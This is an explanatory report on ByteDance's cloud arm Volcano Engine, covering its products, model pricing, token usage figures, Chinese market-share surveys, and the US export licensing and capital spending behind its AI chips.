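# Volcano Engine: ByteDance's cloud arm and its role in Chinese AI compute

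## Volcano Engine's history, products and place in ByteDance

Volcano Engine, also written Volcengine (Huoshan Yinqing in Chinese), is the cloud computing and AI platform of ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, its mainland counterpart Douyin and the news app Jinri Toutiao. It rents servers, storage and databases to other companies and sells them access to AI models, chiefly ByteDance's own Doubao family. Researchers who follow AI competition watch it because it is among the largest sellers of AI model access in China, and because US export controls restrict the advanced chips it needs. Its sales are also one of the few public signs of how much Chinese companies use AI from day to day.

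### From recommendation software to AI models

Volcano Engine at first sold mostly software that ByteDance had written for its own apps. Outside companies had asked for years to use it, according to Ng in *ByteDance to serve enterprise clients with eruption of data via Volcano Engine*, and ByteDance eventually ran a trial with the phone maker Vivo. An adapted version of ByteDance's recommendation engine, the software that picks what each user sees next, raised Vivo's advertising revenue per user by 17%. Yang Zhenyuan, a ByteDance vice president, compared this to Amazon, whose internal engineering tools grew into Amazon Web Services.

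The safest launch dates for Volcano Engine are June 2020 for the product and June 2021 for the brand. Sources disagree about the year mostly because ByteDance launched the business twice. Lin, in *What is ByteDance's new enterprise product Volcano Engine all about?*, described the first launch, on June 22, 2020, with twelve products such as video streaming, data analysis, recommendation and gesture recognition, which Haier used in refrigerators. On June 10, 2021, ByteDance relaunched Volcano Engine as a brand for a wider set of corporate clients and said it had already been operating for a year (Euronews, 2021). Articles that give 2021, such as Caixin's *ByteDance's Cloud Unit Lures AI Ventures With New Products* (2023), count from the relaunch. Ng mentions limited availability from 2019, and Pandaily's *ByteDance To Launch Cloud Service Volcano Engine* says a service called Byte Cloud held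 a small public test in February 2020 before it took the new name.

When Volcano Engine first launched, a spokesperson denied any current plan to enter the cloud industry. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had talked in 2016 of working on databases, cloud computing and chips, and in August 2020 the company bought CaiCloud, an independent cloud platform, according to the blog Interconnected. On December 2, 2021, about eighteen months after the denial, Volcano Engine released a full cloud range of 78 services covering infrastructure, video delivery, data processing and AI, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's Cloud Service Volcengine Releases Full Range of Cloud Products* (2021). By then ByteDance had made it a separate business unit, according to Gabriella's *ByteDance launches cloud computing targeting V2X field* (2021). It entered the market late, when Alibaba and Tencent already dominated.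 Caixin's *Amid Platform Crackdown, TikTok-Owner ByteDance Looks to the Cloud* (2021) linked the move to Beijing's tightening regulation of internet companies, which gave ByteDance a reason to look for revenue outside its consumer apps.

Volcano Engine's turn to AI began with selling computing power to other companies that develop models. In April 2023, while Alibaba and Baidu raced to build rivals to ChatGPT, it released a platform for training large models. *ByteDance's Cloud Computing Unit Volcano Engine Says It Won't Develop Large AI* (Lv, 2023) reports that its president, Tan Dai, said it would supply computing power to model developers and would not develop large models itself. According to DoNews' *火山引擎*, the training platform, which could link ten thousand chips in one job, came out on April 18, and Volcano Ark, a platform for calling finished models over the internet, followed just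 over two months later, on June 28. In May 2024 ByteDance put its own Doubao models on sale. Tan's 2023 statement still holds in a narrow sense, because a different part of ByteDance builds the Doubao models.

### Who trains, who buys and who sells

Seed, ByteDance's research team, trains the Doubao models and writes much of the software used to train them. Slides that Li presented for Seed's infrastructure group in 2026 place veScale, an internal library for very large training runs, beneath models such as Seed 2.0 and the video generator Seedance, and beneath apps such as the chatbot also called Doubao. ByteDance as a group buys or leases the chips and data centers, and Volcano Engine sells access to what runs on them.

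Because of this arrangement, outsiders can seldom split a figure for chips or spending between the cloud arm and ByteDance's own apps. The two often use the same model. When ByteDance upgraded its image-editing model in July 2025, companies got it through Volcano Ark and consumers got it in the Doubao and Jimeng apps, according to *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Supercharges AI Offerings With Major Model Upgrades* (zhangxinyue, 2025). Computing capacity can also move between uses. Tang (2023) describes how ByteDance engineers take servers that a busy app leaves idle in quiet hours, lend them to lower-priority work and return them when traffic picks up. If ByteDance treats its AI chips the same way, no chip is permanently assigned to one part of the company, and even a complete purchase record would not show how much of the fleet serves paying customers.

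Usage figures have the same weakness. *字节越来越善变了* (虎嗅, 2026) cites people in the industry who say that the published total for Doubao models includes AI features in Douyin, Toutiao and the Doubao chatbot, and that nobody outside can tell what share comes from external customers. They described this as passing money from the left hand to the right. Processing a token (a short piece of text or other data, the unit in which models read and write) takes computing power whoever requested it, so the totals still measure ByteDance's whole AI load, but Volcano Engine's sales are an unknown part of that load.

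### One request through Volcano Ark

Volcano Ark is a model-as-a-service (MaaS) platform, where customers pay to use models that run on Volcano Engine's computers. In June 2026 the main Doubao choices were Doubao-Seed-2.1 Pro and a cheaper Turbo version. Tan also described Seed Evolving, a line that changes every week or two, for customers who always want the newest version; others prefer a fixed, predictable model, according to Cheng in *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*, an English version of Tan's interview with the Chinese news outlet 36Kr.

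Volcano Engine also offers models from rival Chinese developers. On December 2, 2026, its Volcano Ark platform added GLM-5.4, the flagship model of the developer Zhipu, according to 第一财经's *GLM-5.4正式上线火山方舟* (2026). tokencalc's *Volcengine Models*, an automatically compiled price list, shows older versions of DeepSeek, GLM and Moonshot's Kimi on the platform, but it is weak evidence of what is available today. The current offering is clearer for Doubao Work, ByteDance's workplace assistant, whose corporate customers have been able to switch between DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models in one workspace since October 29, according to 站长之家's *豆包工作正式接入DeepSeek、Kimi与GLM，企业采购彻底省心了*. Volcano Engine's business and Doubao's usage therefore only partly overlap, because some Doubao tokens are never sold and some of Volcano Engine's sales are of other companies' models.

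The customer's program then sends its text, images or video to Volcano Ark through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, along with a key that identifies the account. Volcano Ark passes the request to a group of chips that already hold the chosen model in memory. The chips run the finished model to produce an answer, a step called inference. The model processes the input tokens together, then generates the output one token at a time, since each new token depends on those before it. A meter counts both input and output tokens. For Doubao 2.1 Pro, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and input that the system has recently processed and stored costs a fifth of the normal input price, according to the price list in itnews' *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Denies IPO Plans, Unveils Doubao 2.1*.

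The economics depend on what the chip does between two output tokens. To write a token it must fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set, from memory. For a single request this fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic. But one fetch can serve many requests at once, a technique called batching. If a fetch takes *W* milliseconds and each request in the batch adds *r* milliseconds of its own work, a batch of *B* requests yields

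*B* / (*W* + *B* × *r*) tokens per millisecond.

With the invented values *W* = 20 and *r* = 0.5, a single request gets about 49 tokens a second, which is the chip's entire output. With forty requests in the batch, each customer gets 25 tokens a second and the chip produces 1,000. Total output rises about twentyfold, while each customer waits roughly twice as long per token. Few companies have forty requests waiting at any given moment of the night, but a platform with many customers usually does.

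Pooling also evens out demand over time. A company with its own chips must buy enough for its busiest hour, so some sit idle at other times, like the web servers Tang describes. Small jobs also waste capacity, because a program with a whole chip to itself may use little of it. For customers who rent chips directly, 火山引擎's *mGPU 技术揭秘* describes software that divides the computing power of each graphics processor (GPU) into a hundred slices, so that several programs can share it without interfering with one another.

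Demand evens out only partly, because business customers tend to work the same hours. Tan told 36Kr that Seedance 2.0 carries more than twice as much load on weekdays as on weekends; earlier video models, which people used mostly for fun, were busier on weekends. A cloud company with only business customers would have idle chips on weekends. ByteDance could use those chips for its consumer apps and training runs, which gives it an advantage over smaller cloud companies and is another reason Volcano Engine's accounts are hard to separate from its parent's.

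### Agents and office software

Much of what Volcano Engine now offers companies builds on these model calls. Its Volcengine product list still includes the usual cloud services, such as servers, databases, private networks and firewalls, but the newer products are mostly for agents, which are programs in which a model plans a task, uses other software and works through many steps. Coze lets customers build agents with visual tools, and ByteDance released its core as open-source software in July 2025. HiAgent gives employees one workspace for agents suited to their jobs, such as sales or personnel; zhangxinyue names Xiamen University among its users. In September 2026 Volcano Engine was planning to sell closed environments on Arm's new processors where agents could write and run code safely, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Volcano Engine to bring Arm AGI CPU-powered agentic sandboxes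 to market* (2026).

Early in 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that users install on their own machines, spread quickly through China, where people nicknamed it the lobster. Volcano Engine responded on March 9 with ArkClaw, a hosted assistant of the same type that users open in a web page without installing anything. ArkClaw works with several models and with Feishu, ByteDance's office suite. Caixin's *ByteDance’s Volcengine Powers AI Growth with OpenClaw Partnership* (2026) reported that Volcano Engine became an official sponsor of OpenClaw on April 2 and announced that it would help build a Chinese mirror of ClawHub, the project's library of add-on skills. OpenAI, Baidu and Tencent were also sponsors. Volcano Engine has a commercial interest in agents because they call a model repeatedly during long tasks, and it bills for every token.

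The enterprise version of Doubao can read a company's Feishu documents, spreadsheets, meetings and group chats, and answer questions from the company's knowledge base. It includes access controls and security audits. In one example from 王's *字节跳动重组AI业务线*, an employee starts from the minutes of a project meeting and asks the agent to draw up a to-do list, pull in the relevant business tables and build a small dashboard. Volcano Engine was also building ADrive, a cloud drive for companies, for launch in September 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans standalone intelligent cloud drive ADrive* (2026).

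### BytePlus and the delay of Seedance 2.0

Outside mainland China, ByteDance sells these services as BytePlus, which Tan says it set up in the same year as Volcano Engine. BytePlus started with technology similar to Volcano Engine's. *ByteDance monetizes recommendation stack*, from the investor research site Sacra, describes BytePlus as a way to sell the systems that choose videos, advertisements and products in ByteDance's apps, in the form of APIs and business software. AI models, particularly Seedance, have since become a large part of the foreign business.

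The global launch of Seedance 2.0 stalled in early 2026. The model became popular in China before the Lunar New Year, but ByteDance was still limiting the API to itself and a few partners on March 5 and had not launched the model abroad by March 25, according to DoNews. Volcano Engine opened the API in April. Tan attributed the gap of at least two months mainly to work on copyright protection. He said overseas markets accounted for almost half of Seedance's business by late June. His figure covers the whole Seedance line, and he gave no amounts. Some of those foreign sales may come from Chinese makers of creative software who are expanding abroad, whom he mentioned alongside foreign customers such as the advertising company WPP.

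### The reorganization of July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, ByteDance ran Feishu and Volcano Engine as separate top-level units, ranked equally with Douyin and TikTok. The two shared many customers but little else. 钛媒体's *字节调整飞书、火山、豆包组织架构，ToB业务走向一体化* (2026) argues that agents ended the case for separate units, because a useful office agent needs Volcano Engine's models and computing as well as the documents, staff lists and permissions that Feishu holds. Competition was another reason to combine them. Tencent's office agent WorkBuddy had 20.97 million visits in June, more than the comparable ByteDance and Alibaba products combined, according to 黄's *字节AI战略，变了* (2026).

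On July 30 ByteDance merged Feishu's product team into Doubao's, under the Doubao head Zhao Qi. It combined Feishu's marketing, sales and customer service staff with Volcano Engine's in a new organization, the Creativity Service Platform, under Tan Dai. 李 (2026) adds in *字节跳动调整AI业务组织,对豆包、飞书与火山引擎进行重组整合* that Feishu's existing products stay as they are and that Tan's organization now sells both model use and office software. ByteDance already divided the work this way for some products, such as the enterprise versions of Coze and the coding tool TRAE, which the Doubao side builds and Volcano Engine sells.

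The merger makes Volcano Engine more central to ByteDance but harder to measure. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, had said in June that its MaaS business was becoming one of the company's basic businesses. Revenue figures from Tan's organization may now include Feishu subscriptions, which have little to do with AI computing. A separate stock market listing would make Volcano Engine's finances clearer by requiring it to publish audited accounts. On June 23, five weeks before the reorganization, Tan told reporters that as far as he knew there were "no plans for a separate spin-off IPO", according to itnews, a small news site.

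## Company figures and market surveys on its share of Chinese model serving

Surveys put Volcano Engine's share in China at between 3% and nearly 50%, depending on which market they measure. Its share is highest where companies pay for model use by the token, a market in which the research firm IDC credited it with 49.5% of the tokens in 2025. ByteDance reports token totals many times larger than IDC's, but only about a tenth of the tokens it reports seem to come from the customers IDC counts.

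### The price war of May 2024

Volcano Engine put the Doubao models on sale on May 15, 2024, pricing the main model at 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens, or 0.8 yuan (about 11 US cents) per million. The claim that Doubao was 99.3% cheaper than the industry average assumes a market price of 0.12 yuan per thousand tokens for similar models, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Released DouBao Large Model*. That benchmark looks high, since Alibaba's Qwen-Long model then cost 0.02 yuan per thousand tokens, a sixth as much.

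Rivals reacted within days. On May 21 Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million tokens, just below Doubao's price, and four hours later Baidu made Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite free, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. China Daily reported that Tencent cut the prices of its Hunyuan models and that the speech-technology company iFlytek made some of its models free. Caixin Global (2024) described Tencent's cut as a response to ByteDance.

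Cheaper inference explains part of Volcano Engine's low price. Cheng's *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market* describes two techniques that the company applied at scale relatively early. One processes the prompt and generates the answer on separate groups of chips, each suited to its task. The other stores intermediate results so that the model does not reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. Tan Dai said the company cut prices "all the way" once it saw that technology could lower costs.

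But Volcano Engine was also using low prices to gain volume. It made token consumption a core target and gave its sales staff several times as much credit for selling model use as for selling the same value of ordinary cloud services. ByteDance published no costs, so outsiders can't tell whether it lost money on each token in 2024. Both explanations can be true, because batching lowers the cost per token, and a price below cost at launch could have become profitable once enough customers arrived.

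A third possibility is that Volcano Engine was reacting to DeepSeek, which had released its low-priced V2 model earlier the same month. Little besides the timing supports this, and Cheng's account of the decision does not mention DeepSeek.

### Prices in 2026

Volcano Engine's flagship model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, was released in June 2026 and costs 6 yuan per million input tokens, 1.2 yuan per million cached input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). The basic input price is 7.5 times its predecessor's launch price in 2024.

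Volcano Engine advertises an average price of 1.96 yuan per million tokens for coding and agents, according to 张 in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线*. At list prices, this average requires at least 84% of the tokens to be stored input. That is plausible for agents, which send the same long history back to the model at every step, but a customer with short, varied requests would pay far more per token.

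Tan no longer presents low prices as the main attraction. Cheng reports that Tan told 36Kr models were cheap in 2024 because they "were only worth that much at the time", and that better models can be priced higher. He judges a price by whether customers gain at least two to three times what it costs them to switch. For example, he said one second of advertising film might once have cost 100 yuan to shoot but costs a few yuan with Seedance.

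The whole market has moved in the direction Tan describes. 钛媒体's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实* calculates from IDC data that average revenue per million tokens rose from about 2.0 yuan in the first half of 2025 to 3.7 yuan a year later. Video probably caused the rise, since Seedance 2.0 costs 28 to 46 yuan per million tokens and a 15-second clip uses about 309,000 tokens. Providers kept competing on text prices, and Volcano Engine promoted Doubao 2.1 Pro as nearly 80% cheaper to use than Anthropic's leading models.

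### The company's token totals

ByteDance's published totals cover all use of the Doubao models, although some reports attribute them to Volcano Engine alone.

| Date | Tokens per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 120 billion | Company statement |
| June 2025 | At most 18 trillion | Calculated from the company's claim of more than tenfold growth in the year to June 2026 |
| Late January 2026 | About 60 trillion | Calculated from the growth reported in March |
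| March 25, 2026 | Over 100 trillion | Report by the Chinese outlet LatePost |
| April 2, 2026 | Over 120 trillion | Press report |
| June 23, 2026 | Over 180 trillion | Company statement |

The first and last figures both come from 李 (2026), *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro*, and amount to 1,500-fold growth in two years. The March figure comes from CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026), which cites LatePost's statement that use had grown by more than 60% in under two months. According to the introduction to Tan's 36Kr interview, however, use rose 50% between the end of 2025 and June, which would put the December total at 120 trillion, higher than in March. The 50% probably refers to growth since April.

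National totals don't give a reliable estimate of ByteDance's share. China's National Data Administration counted over 140 trillion tokens a day in March, and the national figure passed 500 trillion in June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Dividing ByteDance's totals by these figures gives it about 71% of the country's tokens in March and 36% in June. Its share is unlikely to have fallen that much in three months. The national count may have begun to cover more usage, and ByteDance's total includes some use abroad.

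### How the choice of market changes the share

| Market | Period | Measured by | Volcano Engine | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise use of models on public clouds (IDC) | 2025 | Tokens | 49.5% | 28% |
| All model-as-a-service (IDC) | First half 2026 | Revenue | 45.1% | About 25% (estimate by 钛媒体) |
| Language models only (IDC) | First half 2026 | Revenue | 10.2% | 46.6% |
| AI car-cockpit services (IDC) | First half 2026 | Revenue | 45% | Second place |
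| AI cloud (IDC) | First half 2025 | Revenue | Nearly 13% | 23% |
| AI cloud (Omdia) | First half 2025 | Revenue | 14.8% | 35.8% |

IDC put Volcano Engine's share at 49.5% of the 1,944 trillion tokens that companies used in 2025 by calling models on public clouds. The total excludes ByteDance's consumer apps and model use inside businesses such as Douyin and Feishu, so internal traffic does not inflate the share. Volcano Engine's share of revenue was a few percentage points lower because it charged less per token than the average seller.

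In October 2026, Volcano Engine and Alibaba Cloud each announced that it ranked first in the same IDC report. Volcano Engine was referring to the whole MaaS market, which 电子产品世界's *中国MaaS市场实现近9倍增长* (2026) puts at 10.63 billion yuan for the first half of the year. Alibaba Cloud was referring only to language models, which brought in 47.0% of that revenue. Video generation brought in 32.7%, and other kinds of model made up the rest. Volcano Engine came third in the language-model ranking, just behind Zhipu, according to 华尔街见闻's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一* (2026).

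Both claims are correct, because the two companies earn most of their MaaS revenue from different kinds of models. 钛媒体 estimates that about 89% of Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue came from video and other non-language models, while about 87% of Alibaba's came from language models. Volcano Engine's lead in revenue therefore depends heavily on Seedance. Tan acknowledged in June that Seedance accounted for more than half of MaaS growth, though he expects language models to become the larger market.

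Volcano Engine's share is smaller in surveys that include rented chips. It earned $390 million from AI cloud services in the first half of 2025, nearly 13% of the market, according to *ByteDance targets Alibaba with aggressive AI cloud expansion* (Gülen, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. ByteDance had only about 3% of the overall Chinese cloud market. The research firm Omdia found a similar ranking for AI cloud in that half-year, with Huawei at 13.1%, close behind Volcano Engine, according to *International authoritative report* (gmt8press, 2025).

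Alibaba has since extended its lead in Omdia's ranking, with 38.1% of the 56.7 billion yuan market for the whole of 2025. Infrastructure such as chips, storage and networks made up about 69% of that market. Omdia divides the rest into 13.2 billion yuan for services that help customers build and adapt models, where Alibaba led with 42.3%, and 4.3 billion yuan for ready-made model APIs. The API category is the closest to what IDC counts as MaaS, and Alibaba Cloud's announcement, reproduced in 新浪网's *中国AI云市场阿里云占比38.1%稳居第一！* (2026), does not claim first place in that category.

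The car-cockpit ranking covers a much smaller business. IDC counted model access, software, applications and operating services for AI inside cars, and excluded screens and chips. Volcano Engine's 45% share of this 710 million yuan market was worth about 320 million yuan over six months. The company said more than 7 million vehicles carry Doubao models, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026).

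### Why ByteDance's totals exceed IDC's

IDC's 2025 figures imply a daily average for Volcano Engine of

1,944 trillion × 0.495 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.6 trillion tokens.

ByteDance's total of 180 trillion for June 2026 is almost 70 times as large. Much of the gap comes from the difference in dates, since the first number is an average for all of 2025 and the second is from mid-2026.

IDC's half-year data allow a fairer comparison. IDC counted 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, of which Volcano Engine had 49%, according to Yicai Global (2025). Volcano Engine's share was therefore about 1.5 trillion tokens a day. Subtracting its first-half total from the full-year figure leaves about 3.8 trillion a day for the second half. ByteDance's total grew from at most 18 trillion a day in June 2025 to about 60 trillion in late January 2026, so with steady growth it would have averaged roughly 30 trillion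 a day over those months. Growth thus accounts for a factor of eight or nine in the earlier comparison, and an eightfold difference remains between what ByteDance processed and what IDC counted as Volcano Engine's enterprise sales.

The same check shows a wider gap for the first half of 2026. IDC put the whole market at 2,857.9 trillion tokens, or 15.8 trillion a day, while ByteDance's dated totals suggest an average of about 110 trillion a day. If Volcano Engine still had half the market, its enterprise customers used about 8 trillion tokens a day, or 7% of ByteDance's total. Its share may have been lower, given its small share of language-model revenue. Even if it had served the entire market IDC measured, those customers would have accounted for only about 14% of ByteDance's total.

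ByteDance's own apps probably make up most of the remainder. Sales abroad contribute too, but LatePost reported in March that use came mainly from China. Chat alone is unlikely to explain so many tokens. The Doubao chatbot has over 200 million daily users. If it had generated all the rest of June's total, each user would have used more than 800,000 tokens a day. That is over 600,000 English words at the rate Fortune (2024) gives for ChatGPT, 750 words per thousand tokens. Video generation and automated work inside ByteDance's other apps probably account for much of the load.

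Token totals are also hard to convert into chip counts. A small model can produce many more tokens on a given chip than a large one, and cached input takes much less computation than new output, a difference Volcano Engine's prices reflect. Without a breakdown by model and token type, 180 trillion tokens a day could correspond to very different numbers of chips, and the total doesn't show whether those chips are Nvidia's or Chinese.

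High use does not prove that a model is good or profitable. ByteDance chooses which model runs in its own apps, so much of the token count reflects its decision rather than customers' preferences. The Doubao chatbot earned less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions, according to a LatePost report cited in 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026).

### Revenue and targets

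The best outside estimate of Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue is about 4.8 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, or 45.1% of the market as measured by IDC. Most other figures come from press reports that cite unnamed sources. LatePost reported in March that Volcano Engine had raised its 2026 target, originally more than 10 billion yuan. Later reports put the new target at 15 billion yuan, and one on October 30 said the company had raised it again. Tan confirmed to 36Kr in June that the target had gone up but would not discuss the amount.

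To reach even 15 billion yuan, Volcano Engine would need about 10.2 billion in the second half, more than twice what IDC measured for the first. Seedance's reported revenue makes that seem less unlikely: DoNews carried a report on June 3, again without a named source, that Seedance 2.0 had earned over 1 billion yuan in a single month. Some of that money probably came from abroad, outside the market IDC measures.

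In July, news outlets reported that ByteDance's AI revenue had reached about $4 billion a year. *ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls this the most that any Chinese company has disclosed. *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026) describes it as the annualized revenue of ByteDance's large-model business, which may include sales that Volcano Engine does not handle. An annualized figure projects recent sales over a full year, so $4 billion, or roughly 27 billion yuan, can exceed the 2026 target without contradicting it. Alibaba's nearest equivalent, which includes software subscriptions, was above 16 billion yuan in August. American companies are far ahead of both. *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares ByteDance's $4 billion with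 an estimated $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together.

Profit is harder to establish. Tan said Volcano Engine has always wanted "scale with gross margin", meaning sales that exceed the direct cost of providing the service. 钛媒体 cites press reports of a MaaS gross margin above 55% in the first half of 2026. If those reports are correct, Volcano Engine's model sales exceeded their direct costs overall by then, although high-priced video could have offset thin margins or losses on text. Gross margin also excludes costs such as research, and ByteDance as a whole was spending heavily on AI. Its net profit fell to $20 billion in the same half-year, according to three people familiar with its finances cited in TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026).

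## Press reports and site tracking on its chips and data centers in China

ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data center capacity, but it doesn't publish that figure or a count of its AI chips. Outside estimates come mostly from unnamed sources in press reports, analysts who estimate chip shipments, and researchers who track individual buildings. Unnamed sources can reveal a plan months before anyone signs a contract, but plans change, and a source may know only part of one. Shipment estimates show roughly how many chips a company bought, but not where it installed them. Researchers who track buildings can see that a site exists and estimate its power capacity, but they usually have to infer which chips are inside and who rents it. All of this evidence concerns ByteDance as a whole, not Volcano Engine alone.

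### Nvidia chips before the H200

In October 2022 the US began restricting sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the A800, whose slower links between chips kept it within the rules, and Chinese companies hurried to buy it before the rules tightened again. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had stockpiled at least 10,000 Nvidia chips and ordered nearly 70,000 A800s for delivery in 2024. Two months later the US restricted the A800 too, so ByteDance may never have received much of that order.

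Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. The US measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. For the H20 that is

148 × 16 = 2,368,

just under 2,400, one of the thresholds in the October 2023 rules. Nvidia's H100, which the US does not allow into China, scores more than six times as high. But the H20 kept very fast memory, which matters most when a model is generating text, so it was much better suited to inference than to training.

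The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s. Without a breakdown by model, that total is a poor measure of computing power. Researchers often convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does. An H20 counts as about 0.15 H100s, so if all 230,000 chips had been H20s, they would have equaled about 34,000 H100s. This method ignores memory, which makes it a poor guide to inference performance. For example, it counts an H200 as one H100, although the H200's memory is about 1.4 times as fast.

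In April 2025 the US government required a license to export Nvidia's H20 to China, which halted sales, and in July it agreed to let them resume. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional panel on China, then asked the Commerce Department how it would keep the chips away from the Chinese military. Sales of Nvidia chips in China also came to depend on Beijing's approval. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, according to the Financial Times.

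### The H200 after December 2025

Nvidia's H200 is far more powerful than the H20. By December 20, 2025, the Trump administration was moving to approve licenses for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). A rule the following month replaced near-automatic refusal of these licenses with case-by-case review. Applicants must show that the sale won't reduce supply to US customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The screening condition matters for Volcano Engine because it rents computing to other companies. China may import no more than half the number of chips sold in the US, and the US government takes up to 25% of the revenue, according to Washington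 Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

The best evidence on approvals comes from normally confidential US license records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on November 19, 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports two entries for ByteDance in the tables, 75,000 Nvidia chips for Beijing Bytedance and 75,000 AMD chips for a subsidiary. Both were listed as "Approved, not shipped" as of May 11.

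Mast had introduced a bill to give Congress oversight of such sales, but his position in this dispute is no reason to doubt the counts. It is less clear how BIS reached its decisions. In *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a press report that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over the objections of other agencies.

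Deliveries lagged far behind approvals. On February 24 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Kessler told a House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. The first report of a sizable delivery to ByteDance came in August, when the Financial Times wrote that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which summarizes that report, says the US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. That is more than the 75,000 in the May records, perhaps because BIS had approved more since.

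By then Beijing was the main obstacle. It had not allowed any H200 imports as of early May, and in August it still wanted companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers could grow. Chinese regulators let companies ship them to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so shipping a chip there requires an American license, and moving it to the mainland also requires Beijing's consent.

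Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending October 25 but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also cites a report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figure, because even if the whole $2.4 billion had paid for those chips, they would have cost $4,000 each, and an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Few chips had shipped by July, so earlier sales can't explain much of the gap. The 600,000 figure is probably too high or includes chips that Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold.

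The US had approved 150,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for ByteDance by May, and press reports describe deliveries of about 10,000 H200s to the mainland. It is unknown how many of those ByteDance has installed and is using.

### Capital expenditure and borrowing

ByteDance raised its 2026 capital spending plans by at least 25%, according to Feng (2026), *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, which cites two people familiar with the budget. By September the company was considering spending much more, according to Dina (2026), *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*.

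| Reported | Capital expenditure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 160 billion yuan for 2026 | Preliminary plan |
| May 2026 | Over 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) for 2026 | Raised plan |
| September 2026 | Up to $70 billion a year | Under discussion |

Press reports also mention a possible $100 billion for 2027. None of these amounts is a record of money spent. Part of the May increase covered higher memory chip prices, so not all of it went to extra computing. According to Feng, ByteDance set aside a larger share of the budget for Chinese AI chips to reduce political risk and follow Beijing's wishes.

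Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend roughly $725 billion in 2026, an average of about $181 billion each. ByteDance's $30 billion is about 4% of their total. Dina writes that $70 billion a year would put ByteDance in the same bracket as the big American cloud companies, which seems generous, since it is less than 40% of the four companies' average. But capital expenditure leaves out rent, and ByteDance rents nearly all its data centers in China, while the American companies own many of theirs, so the comparison makes ByteDance's expansion look somewhat smaller than it is.

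ByteDance is probably among the largest spenders in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and describes ByteDance as the largest spender of all. The May plan works out at $7.5 billion a quarter, a little above the average for the other three, but that average doesn't show how much the largest of them spent.

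ByteDance's profits could cover the May plan but not the larger ones. Its first-half net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion, even though revenue rose around 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. The purchases will keep reducing profit after the buying ends, because companies spread the cost of chips and servers over several years in their accounts.

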